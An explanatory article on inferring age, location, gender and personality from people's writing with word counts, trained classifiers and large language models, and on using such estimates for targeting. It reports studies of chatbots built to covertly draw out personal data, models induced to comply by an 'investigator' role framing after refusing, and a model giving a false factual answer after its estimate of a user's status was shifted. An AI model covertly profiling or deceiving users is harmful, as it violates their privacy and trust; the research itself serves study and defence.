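# Inferring personality, age and other traits from writing, and using them to target people without consent

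## What trait inference is, and how it differs from disclosure and identification

Trait inference means estimating a person's lasting characteristics, such as age, gender, income, religion or personality, from text in which the person does not state them. People have always done this when reading letters. Computer programs now do it with forum posts, reviews and chat messages. Whoever holds the estimates can use them to choose which advertisement or argument a person sees, with or without that person's consent.

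A short remark can be enough to infer where its writer lives. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example, close to real comments on the discussion site Reddit, in which someone using a pseudonym on a web forum complains about a "nasty intersection" on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." The comment names no place. But according to Transport Victoria's *Hook turns*, the manoeuvre is a right-hand turn from the left-hand lane that keeps intersections clear for trams, and it is most common in the centre and inner suburbs of Melbourne. The term is also Australian (British road engineers say "two-stage turn"). Since the intersection is on the writer's commute, the writer probably lives in the area rather than visiting. Melbourne is therefore the obvious guess. GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained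 on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language, made the same guess and gave the same reason.

The answer is still a guess. Cyclists may make hook turns at most Australian intersections, and scooter riders in Taipei have to make them at many intersections. A cyclist in Brisbane could have written the comment, and then the answer would be wrong even though every step above was sensible.

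Staab and colleagues formally define the task as taking a text *t* written by a person *u* and returning a set of pairs (*a*, *v*), where *a* is an attribute and *v* a value, such as (location, Melbourne) or (age, 47). A pair is correct if *v* matches the true value of *a* for *u*. The task does not require the writer's name or any intention by the writer to convey the trait. Security researchers, including Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, call the task attribute inference, and researchers in language processing call it author profiling. "Profiling" alone is a broader term for any automated processing of personal data, including purchases and browsing as well as writing, to evaluate or predict things about a person.

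### Disclosure, re-identification and recall

A writer discloses a trait by stating it, as in "I am 34". A program that copies out that statement infers nothing. The distinction is less clear with a remark like "off to my twenty-year school reunion". The writer gives no age, but most people leave school at about 18, so the writer is probably about 38. This seems to be inference, because the reader has to assume the usual leaving age, and the estimate would be wrong for someone who finished school at 25.

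Staab and colleagues labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand and graded each label from 1 to 5 by how hard it was to extract. "I am 19 years old" is a 1. A memory of finishing high school five years ago is a 3, since the reader has to work out the age. At level 5, the reader needs a search engine and has to combine clues, such as a street corner and a reference to when cannabis became legal, to work out that the location is Portland. Of the 1,184 labels, 311 are at level 1. About a quarter of the dataset is therefore disclosure in the sense used here, and accuracy on the full dataset partly measures how well a program copies what people said about themselves.

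Disclosing one trait can also give away another. In one example, a Swiss student mentions being 23 and having had to complete "RS", the army's recruit school, before university. The student discloses an age, and a reader can fairly safely infer that the student is male, because Switzerland conscripts only men. Interpreting age clues often requires knowing when the person wrote. Someone who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing as a six-year-old was about 50 in 2013 and about 60 in 2023, so the prompt in the Reddit experiment gave the date of each comment.

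Re-identification means working out which named person wrote an anonymous text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps, building a profile of the writer from their posts and then matching it to a known identity. Trait inference can supply much of the profile. It doesn't identify the writer by itself, since millions of people may share a trait such as living in Melbourne, but a combination of traits quickly reduces the number of possible writers. The paper cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population.

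Trait inference can become identification when the clues are specific enough. Another of the invented Reddit comments contains "kaypoh", a word for a busybody, along with the sentence-ending particles "la" and "leh". This vocabulary points to Singapore or Malaysia, and an aside about the days when "we" were still part of Malaysia narrows it to Singapore, which leaves several million candidates. If the word were used only in a single Alpine valley, and the writer had also mentioned being the local vet, the same kind of reasoning would leave only one person. The practical test is whether the result is a trait or a name. A stalker usually needs the name, but an advertiser often does not, because it can show a message to an account without knowing who owns it. A pseudonym is therefore much weaker protection against trait inference than people may suppose.

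Trait inference also differs from recall, in which an LLM reproduces passages stored from its training data. Researchers call this memorization. Makhlouf and colleagues contrast it with inference, in which the model derives an attribute from the text in front of it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents partly by the role the model plays. It acts as a data store when it repeats training data, as an inference engine when it deduces a trait, and as a search engine when it gathers scattered public facts (their example is the name of someone's cat, which ChatGPT's research tool found in a comment in a web page's code). Recall can expose only what was in the training data, whereas inference works on any text that somebody pastes in, including a message written this morning. Removing every personal record from the training data would do little to prevent inference,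 because the model can also draw on general knowledge, such as where drivers make hook turns.

Experimenters therefore have to check that a model has not memorized its test material. Staab and colleagues gave several models the beginning of each of the 720 longer comments in their dataset and compared the models' continuations with the real endings. The close matches were text such as well-known jokes and web addresses. They could not run the check on Anthropic's Claude models because they had limited access to them. The check also detects only near-verbatim repetition, so it would miss a model that had retained facts about a writer but not the wording.

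The distinction between trait inference and identification is harder to apply to writers who are already famous. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, pasted unpublished drafts into Claude Opus 4.7, and the model named her as their author. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a study of literary style, points out that a model can name an author correctly only by memorizing the text or by matching its style to a profile of the author. The model could not have memorized Piper's unpublished drafts, but matching their style depends on what it retains of her published work. Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) similarly found that a model's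 rating of its familiarity with a name, from 0 to 3, is a good predictor of whether it will attribute that person's writing correctly.

Piper's case is re-identification that relies on recall. If the model then gave her profession and gender, it could be recalling what it knows about her rather than inferring those traits from the draft. For the same reason, tests on well-known authors will tend to overstate a program's ability to infer traits from writing.

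### The Big Five and the self-report score

The hook-turn example works because somebody could check a person's home city. Personality is harder to establish. Most research on inferring it uses the Big Five, the standard model in psychology, which describes a person by their position on five continuous scales. People score higher or lower on each scale, and most score somewhere in the middle, so being an extravert is a matter of degree in a way that living in Melbourne is not.

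- Openness is curiosity, imagination and willingness to entertain new ideas. Low scorers prefer the familiar and the practical.
- Conscientiousness is self-control, diligence and attention to detail. Low scorers are more spontaneous and less organized.
- Extraversion is energy, boldness and an appetite for company. Low scorers are quieter and need less stimulation from other people.
- Agreeableness is kindness, trust and readiness to cooperate. Low scorers are more competitive and more suspicious of others' motives.
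- Neuroticism is a tendency to feel anxious, moody or easily upset. Low scorers stay calm under strain.

Researchers usually judge an inferred personality score by comparing it with a self-report score. The person rates how well questionnaire statements such as "I get chores done right away" describe them, and their score on each dimension is the average of the relevant ratings, with the scale reversed for statements that describe the opposite end of the dimension.

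Personality questionnaires are an imperfect measure of personality. People may flatter themselves or lack insight. They also compare themselves with those around them, so a fairly tidy person in a very tidy family may report being a slob. Their answers vary somewhat from day to day, which limits how accurate any program can appear when judged against them. Psychometricians call a questionnaire's consistency its reliability and express it as a number from 0 to 1. If the reliability is 0.8, even a program that measured everyone's true level exactly would correlate with the questionnaire at only √0.8, or about 0.89. A gap between program and questionnaire may therefore come from errors in either or both. Even when the two agree, the program may have detected how people like to describe themselves, which shapes both their answers and their writing, rather than their character.

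Measuring accuracy raises different problems for other traits. The Reddit labels described above came from human readers who studied the comments, not from the people who wrote them, so a "correct" inference is one that agrees with a careful reader.

### What r and F1 measure

For traits measured on a scale, studies usually report the correlation, *r*, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across people. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire, and a program that has read their posts scores them 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The program has swapped two pairs of neighbours but has the broad order right, and *r* is 0.8. If it scores them 3, 1, 4, 5 and 2 instead, *r* falls to 0.2. The two sets of scores still tend to rise together slightly, but the program has ranked the most extraverted person second from the bottom.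 An *r* of 0.2 can be useful to someone who wants a slight edge across a million people, but it is almost useless for judging any one of them.

The measure also doesn't reflect whether the program's guesses are too high or too low overall. Adding one point to every guess would leave *r* unchanged, even if the program then overrated everybody.

For traits that come as categories, many studies report the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a program's positive labels that are right. Recall, in a sense unrelated to memory, is the share of the true cases that it finds. Say that 20 of 100 writers are over 60. A program labels 25 writers as over 60, and 15 of these really are. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.6, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

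F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

A program gets a high F1 score only if its precision and recall are both high, but the score can mislead when most of the group shares a trait, so it means little without knowing how common the trait is. If 90 of the 100 writers were over 60, a program that labelled everyone "over 60" without reading their writing would have a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95. Makhlouf and colleagues had a similar problem when testing a different privacy attack, and found F1 unreliable because inflated recall raised it.

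### From a text to its writer: the four links

The misuse of trait inference depends on four steps. Someone collects a person's text, and a program infers a trait from it. Someone then selects or words content to fit that trait, and the content affects the person, who never agreed to any of this.

Someone can collect text simply by scraping a public forum. Staab and colleagues also consider leaked chat logs and internal company messages, and *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) adds the prompts and documents that people give to AI systems at work. A chatbot can also elicit the text. Staab and colleagues simulated one that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's home, age and sex. In one run it asked about local events during the festive season, and the simulated user, a software engineer in Zurich, mentioned fondue and mulled wine at the Christmas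 markets.

The third link takes two forms, and a campaign can use either without the other. Targeting means choosing who sees a piece of content by their known or inferred traits. Tailoring means changing a message's wording or argument to fit the reader's traits. For example, a candidate for the Victorian parliament is targeting if they show an advertisement about hook turns only to people who seem to drive in Melbourne. Writing one version about the danger of the junctions for anxious readers and another about the thrill of shaking up the city for extraverted readers would be tailoring.

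Each step can fail separately. The forum may block scrapers, or the writer may have deleted the comment. The inference may be wrong, and the commuter may be that cyclist in Brisbane. The campaign may have an accurate guess about an account but no way to reach it, or only one advertisement to show everybody. The driver may scroll past a perfectly matched advertisement. Or the driver may have signed up for local political messages and agreed to this use of the comments, in which case the inference and targeting have worked and the objection about consent no longer applies.

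Evidence about one link therefore cannot replace evidence about the next. Messages tailored using a program with a high *r* may persuade nobody. An experiment may find that tailored messages do persuade people, but if its personality scores came from questionnaires that participants knowingly filled in, it doesn't show whether scores inferred from their posts would have worked as well. A failed inference doesn't always protect the person, either. If a program wrongly classifies someone as deep in debt based on their posts, they can still receive advertisements for high-interest loans.

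## How programs read traits from writing

Programs infer traits from both the content and the style of writing. Content means topics, places and life events, such as the commute and the hook turn. Style means how someone writes whatever the subject, including spelling, punctuation and above all function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of", "I" and "because". The two overlap somewhat. For example, someone who often writes "my wife" is using the function word "my", but mainly because of the topic. A person who wants to stay private can easily leave out the name of a city, but will find it quite hard to change how often they write "the".

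Argamon, Koppel and colleagues tested style and content separately in *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text*. Their style classifiers used the frequencies of function words and parts of speech. Their content classifiers used the 1,000 words that best separated the groups being compared. The table gives the percentage of writers each classifier labelled correctly, alongside the score from always guessing the most common group.

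| Trait | Commonest group | Style | Content | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 50.0 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 76.1 |
| Age (3 groups) | 42.7 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.7 |
| Native language (5 groups) | 20.0 | 65.1 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Neuroticism (2 groups) | 50.0 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

Style alone predicted bloggers' gender almost as well as content did. It also did far better than chance at identifying the native language of foreign students writing in English, partly because speakers of Russian and Czech, which have no definite article, tend to leave out "the". Speakers of Romance languages sometimes misspell "author" as "outhor", and adding such errors to the style features raised accuracy on native language above 80%.

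The 82.3% accuracy in identifying native language from content words is less impressive than it looks. The words that best identified the Spanish students included "restoration", "comedy" and "hardcastle" (Hardcastle is a family name in an English comedy of 1773). The students wrote on assigned topics, so these words probably reflect what a class in Spain was reading. Argamon and colleagues agree, and warn that results based on content words may not hold outside the experiment.

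Neuroticism shows the opposite pattern. Style predicted it better than content, which did barely better than chance. The texts were essays in which psychology students wrote down their thoughts for 20 minutes, and the more neurotic students referred to themselves more. But the test used only 198 essays, all by students who scored in the top or bottom third on the questionnaire, so it left out people in the middle, where most people are.

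### Counting words in preset categories

The simplest way to turn such evidence into a score is to count words from lists that people drew up beforehand. Psychologists usually do this with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010) describes how LIWC was created and validated. Human judges sorted common words into categories, and the 2007 version had 64 categories, ranging from articles and prepositions to family, work and anger. The program looks up each word of a text, adds one to every category that contains it, and divides the totals by the number of words in the text. If a 200-word post contains "I", "me" or "my" 14 times, it scores 7% on first-person singular pronouns.

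To link a score of 7% to personality, researchers must compare such percentages with the traits of many writers. Pennebaker and King did so in 1999. They first checked that people's scores were reasonably consistent across pieces of writing, using the diaries of inpatients being treated for substance abuse, students' daily assignments and the journal abstracts of social psychologists. They then took the 15 best categories and analysed essays by 838 students. The categories formed four clusters, with the categories in each cluster tending to rise and fall together. The same four clusters appeared in the writing of another 381 students. Finally, they compared the language of more than 1,200 students with their answers to a Big Five questionnaire.

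*Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) summarizes links between personality and word use. Neurotic people used more words for negative emotions, agreeable people used more articles, and introverts used more words that draw distinctions. Pennebaker and King called the effects modest.

LIWC's great advantage is that anyone can see why a text got its score, but its weaknesses come from the same simplicity. It counts "I'm not worried" towards worry. "Crude" may be negative in a student essay and neutral in a report on the oil industry. A preset list can also find only what its makers thought to include. Tal Yarkoni's study of 406 bloggers, which Schwartz and colleagues discuss, found that agreeable people wrote "hug" more often. LIWC would miss this pattern because it has no category for physical affection.

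A word can lead observers to think a writer has a trait without being a sign of that trait, and a program trained on observers' ratings would learn the same mistake. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, a meta-analysis covering 52 LIWC categories, relates each category to writers' own questionnaire scores and, separately, to observers' judgments.

### Learning from labelled writers

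Researchers can collect texts from thousands of writers whose traits they already know and let an algorithm work out which words go with which trait, instead of drawing up word lists themselves. They turn each writer's text into a row of numbers, usually each word's share of the total. The algorithm then finds a weight for each word so that the weighted sums come as close as possible to the known traits. The researchers test these weights on new writers to find out whether the program has found a general pattern or only fitted the quirks of the people it was trained on.

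Jonathan Schler and colleagues built *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, one of the collections that made this possible, for a 2006 study. It holds the posts of 19,320 bloggers: 8,240 aged 13 to 17, 8,086 aged 23 to 27 and 2,994 aged 33 to 47, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. Using both style and content, Schler and colleagues identified a blogger's gender correctly about 80% of the time. The gender and age figures in the table above come from the same bloggers. Teenagers stood out for using "school", "bored" and "dont" without the apostrophe, people in their twenties for "apartment" and "office", and the oldest group for "husband" and "daughter". The collection leaves out everyone aged 18 to 22 or 28 to 32, because a blog can run for years and its writer might move from one age group to the next. These gaps make age somewhat easier to predict than it would be in an unselected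 group.

A program can also estimate age in years. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, published a model for this with a very simple form:

age = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each *x* is the share of a person's writing made up by a certain word, each *w* is that word's weight, and w₀ is a constant. A toy version uses only four words, with invented weights and a constant of 25. Someone has written 1,000 words, with the following counts.

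| Word | Weight (years per use in 1,000 words) | Uses | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| homework | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| lol | −0.5 | 4 | −2 |
| daughter | +2 | 3 | +6 |
| mortgage | +3 | 1 | +3 |

The estimate is 25 + 0 − 2 + 6 + 3 = 32. If the writer were a teacher and had also mentioned homework four times, the estimate would drop six years to 26, although teachers are not younger than other people with mortgages. A real model uses thousands of words, and the teacher's other vocabulary would probably offset some of the error.

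Sap and colleagues found their weights by ridge regression, a method that tries to keep errors small across the training writers while penalizing large weights. It sets all the weights together, which matters because some words tend to occur together. People who write "hair" a lot are also more likely to write "brushing" and "cut", and a model that weighted each word separately would count the same evidence several times. The method can't capture the age pattern of a word like "fiancé", whose use peaks in the twenties, because a single weight can only push the estimate up or down. The program uses the same arithmetic for gender, but labels a writer "female" if the sum is zero or more and "male" if it is negative.

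The weights came from the writing of 72,874 Facebook users. For 1,000 other users, the age estimates correlated with true age at 0.835 and were off by 3.4 years on average. Guessing the average age for everyone would have given an average error of only 6.1 years, because most users were young.

That result used at least 1,000 words from each person. A single word can distort an estimate from a short text. The average Facebook update in this research was about 20 words long, and one "lol" in 20 words is a rate of 50 per 1,000, which lowers the toy model's age estimate by 25 years, to zero. When Sap and colleagues cut the number of messages per person to 20, the correlation for age fell to 0.69. With a single message, it was 0.16.

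Schwartz and colleagues used much the same Facebook data, but they mainly wanted to know which words go with which traits. Nearly 75,000 volunteers had installed an application called My Personality, taken a Big Five questionnaire of 20 to 100 questions and shared their status updates, 15.4 million in all. The researchers call their method "open-vocabulary" because the words they examine come from the updates themselves. They kept words and phrases of up to three words that at least 1% of the volunteers used. An algorithm also sorted the vocabulary into 2,000 topics, such as the days of the week, based on which words tend to occur in the same messages.

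Schwartz and colleagues then tested each word, phrase and topic separately against each trait, adjusting for age and gender when these were not the trait being tested. With tens of thousands of tests, many words would seem linked to a trait by chance, so they required much stronger evidence than usual for each link. Some results were unsurprising. People who live at high elevations talked more about mountains, and people high in neuroticism wrote "sick of" and "depressed" more. Others were harder to guess. Introverts mentioned anime and manga and used Japanese-style emoticons, while emotionally stable people mentioned basketball, snowboarding, church and meetings. These are correlations, and the researchers treat them as suggestions for further study. For example, an active life may make people calmer, or calm people may take up more activities.

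The researchers needed a large sample. When they repeated the gender analysis on random subsets, they found no significant correlations with 50 people, 7 with 500, and 13,152 with 50,000. Small studies can also get the direction of a difference wrong. One study of 100 teenage bloggers found that boys used more emoticons than girls, but several larger studies found the reverse. Before social media, academic psychologists rarely had writing from anything like 50,000 people, whereas large platforms routinely have it from many more.

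Schwartz and colleagues also built models to predict gender, age and personality. The models identified the gender of 91.9% of the users held back for testing, and they predicted all three traits better from the open vocabulary than from LIWC's categories. Building on this approach in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) fitted a model to the language and questionnaire scores of 66,732 Facebook users, then predicted all five personality dimensions for a separate group.

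It is hard to compare these programs when each team tests on its own data. The PAN contests, yearly competitions in digital forensics and writing-style analysis, addressed this by giving all entrants the same labelled texts. Between 2013 and 2018 they included author profiling, usually of age and gender. The 2018 training set contained 100 tweets from each of 3,000 Twitter users, half of them men and half women. The best entry that used only the text of English tweets correctly identified the gender of 82.2% of the test users.

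All of these methods need a new collection of labelled writers for each new trait, which limits misuse to some extent. To predict income, for example, somebody first has to find thousands of people who have written a lot and revealed what they earn.

### Asking a language model

LLMs can infer traits without labelled examples. A person describes the task in plain words and pastes in the text, which researchers call zero-shot inference. Staab and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 1,715 of 1,900 Twitter users from the 2018 PAN training set, or about 90%. They had no access to the official test set, so the comparison with the contest's 82.2% is inexact, but GPT-4 hadn't trained on any of the thousands of labelled users that the specialized programs had learned from.

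The researchers' main experiment used the 520 hand-labelled Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. All the comments came from 381 forums chosen because people there were likely to reveal something about themselves. The aim was to infer eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, current location and place of birth. The researchers prompted the model to act as an expert investigator with experience in online profiling and to play a guessing game. They gave it one person's comments and told it to reason step by step about both the information and the language, then make its three best guesses at each attribute. They supplied the possible answers for sex, education, income and relationship status, and left the other questions open.

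GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The first guess was right about 98% of the time for sex, 93% for place of birth, 92% for relationship status, 86% for location, 78% for age, 72% for occupation, 68% for education and 63% for income. An age counted as right if it was within five years of the label, and a correct but vaguer location, such as "Ohio" for someone in Cleveland, did not count.

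These results are striking, but the two headline figures need to be read with some care. The 95.2% is high partly because of the multiple-choice questions. A program with three guesses can hardly miss when the only options are "male" and "female", and for relationship status three guesses cover all but one of the options. These two attributes make up about two-fifths of the labels.

Staab and colleagues calculated the 85.5% from only the 1,066 labels of which their human readers were fairly certain, out of a possible 4,160 (520 people times eight attributes). For about three-quarters of the facts, they had no answer to compare with GPT-4's guess, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 could work out 85% of the facts about any given Reddit user.

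The comparison favoured the human readers in some ways, because they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the harder cases, while the models saw only dated comments. For 51 labels the readers had relied on the name of the forum, such as one devoted to Houston, and GPT-4 inferred many of these from the text alone. GPT-4 also did better on labels of difficulty 4 than on those of difficulty 3. Level 4 often requires looking something up, such as where people sell a certain local drink, which an LLM may already know, while level 3 requires more reasoning.

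General knowledge of this kind seems to explain much of the result. In a side experiment, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census facts about foreign-born New Yorkers, such as occupation, district and working hours, and asked it to guess others. For place of birth, income and gender, it almost matched classifiers trained on about 100,000 census records. An LLM has therefore learned a fair amount about which traits go together in a population, and it can combine this with clues in the text, including indirect ones. GPT-4 still correctly identified where more than half of the writers lived after a commercial tool had removed the place names.

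The savings in time and money may matter more than the accuracy. Two of the researchers spent a week and 112 hours of work labelling the profiles. GPT-4 did it in 27.5 minutes for about $20. At $20 an hour, the human labour would have cost roughly 100 times as much, and it took about 240 times as long. Part of the difference in time arose because GPT-4 handled eight requests at once and the researchers also graded every label for certainty and difficulty, but a profiler could send many more requests at once. A stalker could always read one person's comments by hand, but at four cents a profile, somebody can profile everyone on a forum.

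Staab and colleagues did not publish the real profiles, to protect the people who wrote them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) created an artificial replacement, SynthPAI, in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. GPT-4 generated 300 fictional people, each with values for the eight attributes and a description of how that person would write. LLM agents playing these people wrote 7,823 comments in 103 discussion threads, arguing with one another under instructions to let their backgrounds show without stating them. GPT-4 tagged what a reader could infer from each comment, and a human checked and graded the tags, which produced 1,110 labels for the fictional people. Volunteers could barely tell the comments from real ones, and tests of 18 models led to the same conclusions as the Reddit data.

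SynthPAI is useful because researchers can work with it without exposing anyone, but its comments are probably easier for models to read traits from than real ones. The final step in building it kept only labels that matched the fictional person's attributes, which removed the wrong labels a careful reader might give to misleading comments, like the one about a hook turn by a cyclist in Brisbane. The comments also reflect how an LLM imagines a 50-year-old nurse or a student in Lagos would write, which another LLM may recognize more easily than the writing of a real nurse or student. The dataset may be harder in one respect, because, as *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, SynthPAI's users have posted less than real Reddit users, and in much shorter comments.

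The Reddit figures come from 2023 models, which much more capable ones have since replaced. Among the Llama 2 models, accuracy rose with size, from 51% for the smallest to 66% for the largest, so current models would probably do better than GPT-4 did on the same comments. Any gain measured on this dataset would be small, though, because GPT-4 already did well on the answers that people could label reliably. Two people labelled a sample, and they agreed on 222 of the 246 answers that both were fairly certain about. GPT-4's first guess was right on 92.7% of those 222. Improvement is more likely to show up in harder tasks, such as naming the author of an unpublished draft, as in Kelsey Piper's case.

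### Chatbots that draw facts out

The methods described so far work on text that already exists. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive assessment and contrasts it with active assessment, in which a program questions the person. A chatbot can ask such questions during an ordinary conversation.

In an early example, Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot that guessed personal facts about its users. In 224 conversations with simulated users built on 20 invented profiles, it guessed 59% of the facts correctly: 60% for location, 50% for age and 68% for sex. The result for sex is not much better than chance, but the result for location is far better, since the user could have lived in any of thousands of cities. However, GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and real people might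 be more careful or much less careful.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, an experiment run from King's College London, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 adults to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four sets of instructions. Benign chatbots simply chatted. Direct ones asked for personal information at every turn. A third kind gave the user something useful, such as a reading list, before asking. Reciprocal chatbots also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience of the chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's purpose and let them withdraw their data.

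Building the chatbots took little skill. The models refused a plain request to collect personal information but complied when the researchers told them to act as an investigator or detective putting together a profile.

More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, most often their age, hobbies and country. In a separate test, a form asked for the same kind of information in return for a more personalized chat, and only 24% of people filled in any of it. The benign chatbots collected almost no personal data. The direct chatbots and those that offered something useful first collected the most. There was no significant difference between these two, possibly because over half of the direct chatbots' conversations also included help the chatbot hadn't been told to give.

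The reciprocal chatbots collected less than these, but still much more than the benign ones. They also caused far less suspicion. Participants trusted them as much as the benign chatbots and were equally unlikely to say that they had made things up. Zhan and colleagues checked some of the answers against the recruitment company's records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct chatbot or one that offered a benefit, and only four to a reciprocal one. Sympathy may therefore draw more truthful answers than blunt questions, even though it draws fewer of them.

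The participants disclosed most of this information directly, for example by typing in their age and country. They also told the chatbots about their worries and their work, and a program can infer more traits from those answers, just as it can from a Reddit comment. They were paid volunteers who knew they were in a study, so the exact rates may not apply to people chatting at home.

### The estimate inside the model

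In every case so far, somebody set up a program to find a trait. An LLM may also form an internal estimate of its user's traits during an ordinary conversation, when nobody has asked for one. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such an estimate in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

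As an LLM processes a conversation, each layer computes rows of numbers, which the LLM uses to produce the next word. In this model each row has 5,120 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict traits from these rows. Like the toy age model, a probe computes a weighted sum, but it uses the LLM's internal numbers instead of word frequencies and converts the total into a probability. One probe might identify older adults, and another might identify people with a college education.

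To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose traits they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model invent 13,900, each with a user of a given age group, gender, level of education or social class. They then added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the internal numbers at that point. The best probes were right for 94% to 98% of conversations not used in training, depending on the trait.

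The unfinished sentence is a possible weakness because it may prompt the model to make an estimate it would not otherwise have made. But Chen and colleagues also trained probes without that sentence, using the model's internal numbers at the end of the user's last message. Those probes were right 91% to 96% of the time, so the information was available before the model began its answer. It is less certain how well this would work for real users, because invented users are probably closer to stereotypes. The researchers had to drop a non-binary category because the generated conversations and the classifiers trained on them confused it with sexual orientation.

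A successful probe shows that a model contains information about a trait, but not that the model uses it. To test this, Chen and colleagues shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction that a probe associated with a trait, kept the question the same and compared the answers. They used 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then had GPT-4 identify which of two answers came from which setting, for example "male" or "female". With the probes trained on users' own messages, GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some of the changes affected factual claims as well as tone and advice. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said that there were no direct flights.

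## How accurate personality inference is

There is no record of anyone's exact level of extraversion, so an "accurate" personality score can mean several things. The score may match the person's own answers to a questionnaire, match what friends or relatives think of them, or predict what the person does, such as how often they go out.

People's answers to a personality questionnaire can differ from how others see them and how they behave. For example, a man may think of himself as sociable even though his sister finds him shy and he spends most weekends at home. If a program scores him as an introvert, the score conflicts with his questionnaire but matches his sister's view and his behavior. Nearly all the research on LLMs uses the questionnaire, so its correlations mostly measure how well a program predicts what people say about themselves.

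### Agreement with questionnaires

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users. The users had installed My Personality, the application that supplied Schwartz and colleagues' data, and had completed a 100-item questionnaire about themselves. Peters and Matz asked the models to rate each user's text from 1 to 5 on each Big Five dimension. The ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.27 on average for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4's correlation was highest for openness, at 0.33, and lowest for conscientiousness, at 0.26.

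The program that Park and colleagues trained on 66,732 Facebook users had reached an average of 0.37. GPT-4 was slightly less accurate than this specialized program, but it didn't need examples from writers whose personality scores were already known.

*On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 2,347 of the 20-minute student essays that Pennebaker and King used, and on the tweets of 294 people. The best correlations between its estimates and the writers' personality scores were 0.25 to 0.29. The paper cites two reviews of older methods, one with correlations of 0.26 to 0.30 and the other with 0.29 to 0.40.

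A program can look accurate without telling people apart, as the tweets show. GPT-4o's openness scores were close to the users' own, but the two were negatively correlated. Most users had rated themselves as fairly open, and GPT-4o rated most of them that way too, so the typical error was small even though the scores were useless for ranking users by openness.

Piastra and Catellani also had GPT-4o rate its confidence in each score. When they cut the number of tweets until the correlations approached zero, the confidence ratings fell but stayed fairly high. On the essays, it rated its confidence higher for high scores than for low ones, but the high scores were no more accurate. A profiler therefore can't reliably pick out the accurate guesses by discarding those the model marks as doubtful.

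In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to infer the personalities of 1,214 Italian Facebook users from two years of their posts. They ran every prompt ten times and averaged the results across runs, years and models. Even so, the correlations between these estimates and the users' self-reports, adjusted for sex and age, ranged only from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. The two models' estimates agreed with each other far more, at 0.58 to 0.83. Marengo and colleagues take this as a sign that both models detect the same real signals in the posts. It may also mean that both have learned the same stereotypes, such as what an extravert's Facebook page looks like, and therefore make the same mistakes.

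In conversations, accuracy depended on the chatbot's instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then answer a 60-question personality questionnaire. The participants knew they were talking to an AI but not why. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot with one of three instructions. The average correlation between inferred and questionnaire scores was 0.12 when the chatbot acted as a helpful assistant, 0.22 when it tried to get to know the user, and 0.44 when it tried to work out the user's Big Five traits without the user noticing. Participants found the covert assessment as natural and pleasant as the getting-acquainted chat.

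Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) make the most favourable claims, in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven commercial LLMs score transcripts of people's spontaneous thoughts and daily video diaries. The scores' agreement with self-ratings equalled or exceeded several benchmarks, including the agreement achieved by specially trained programs and the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by people who know the person. The average of the seven models' scores did best.

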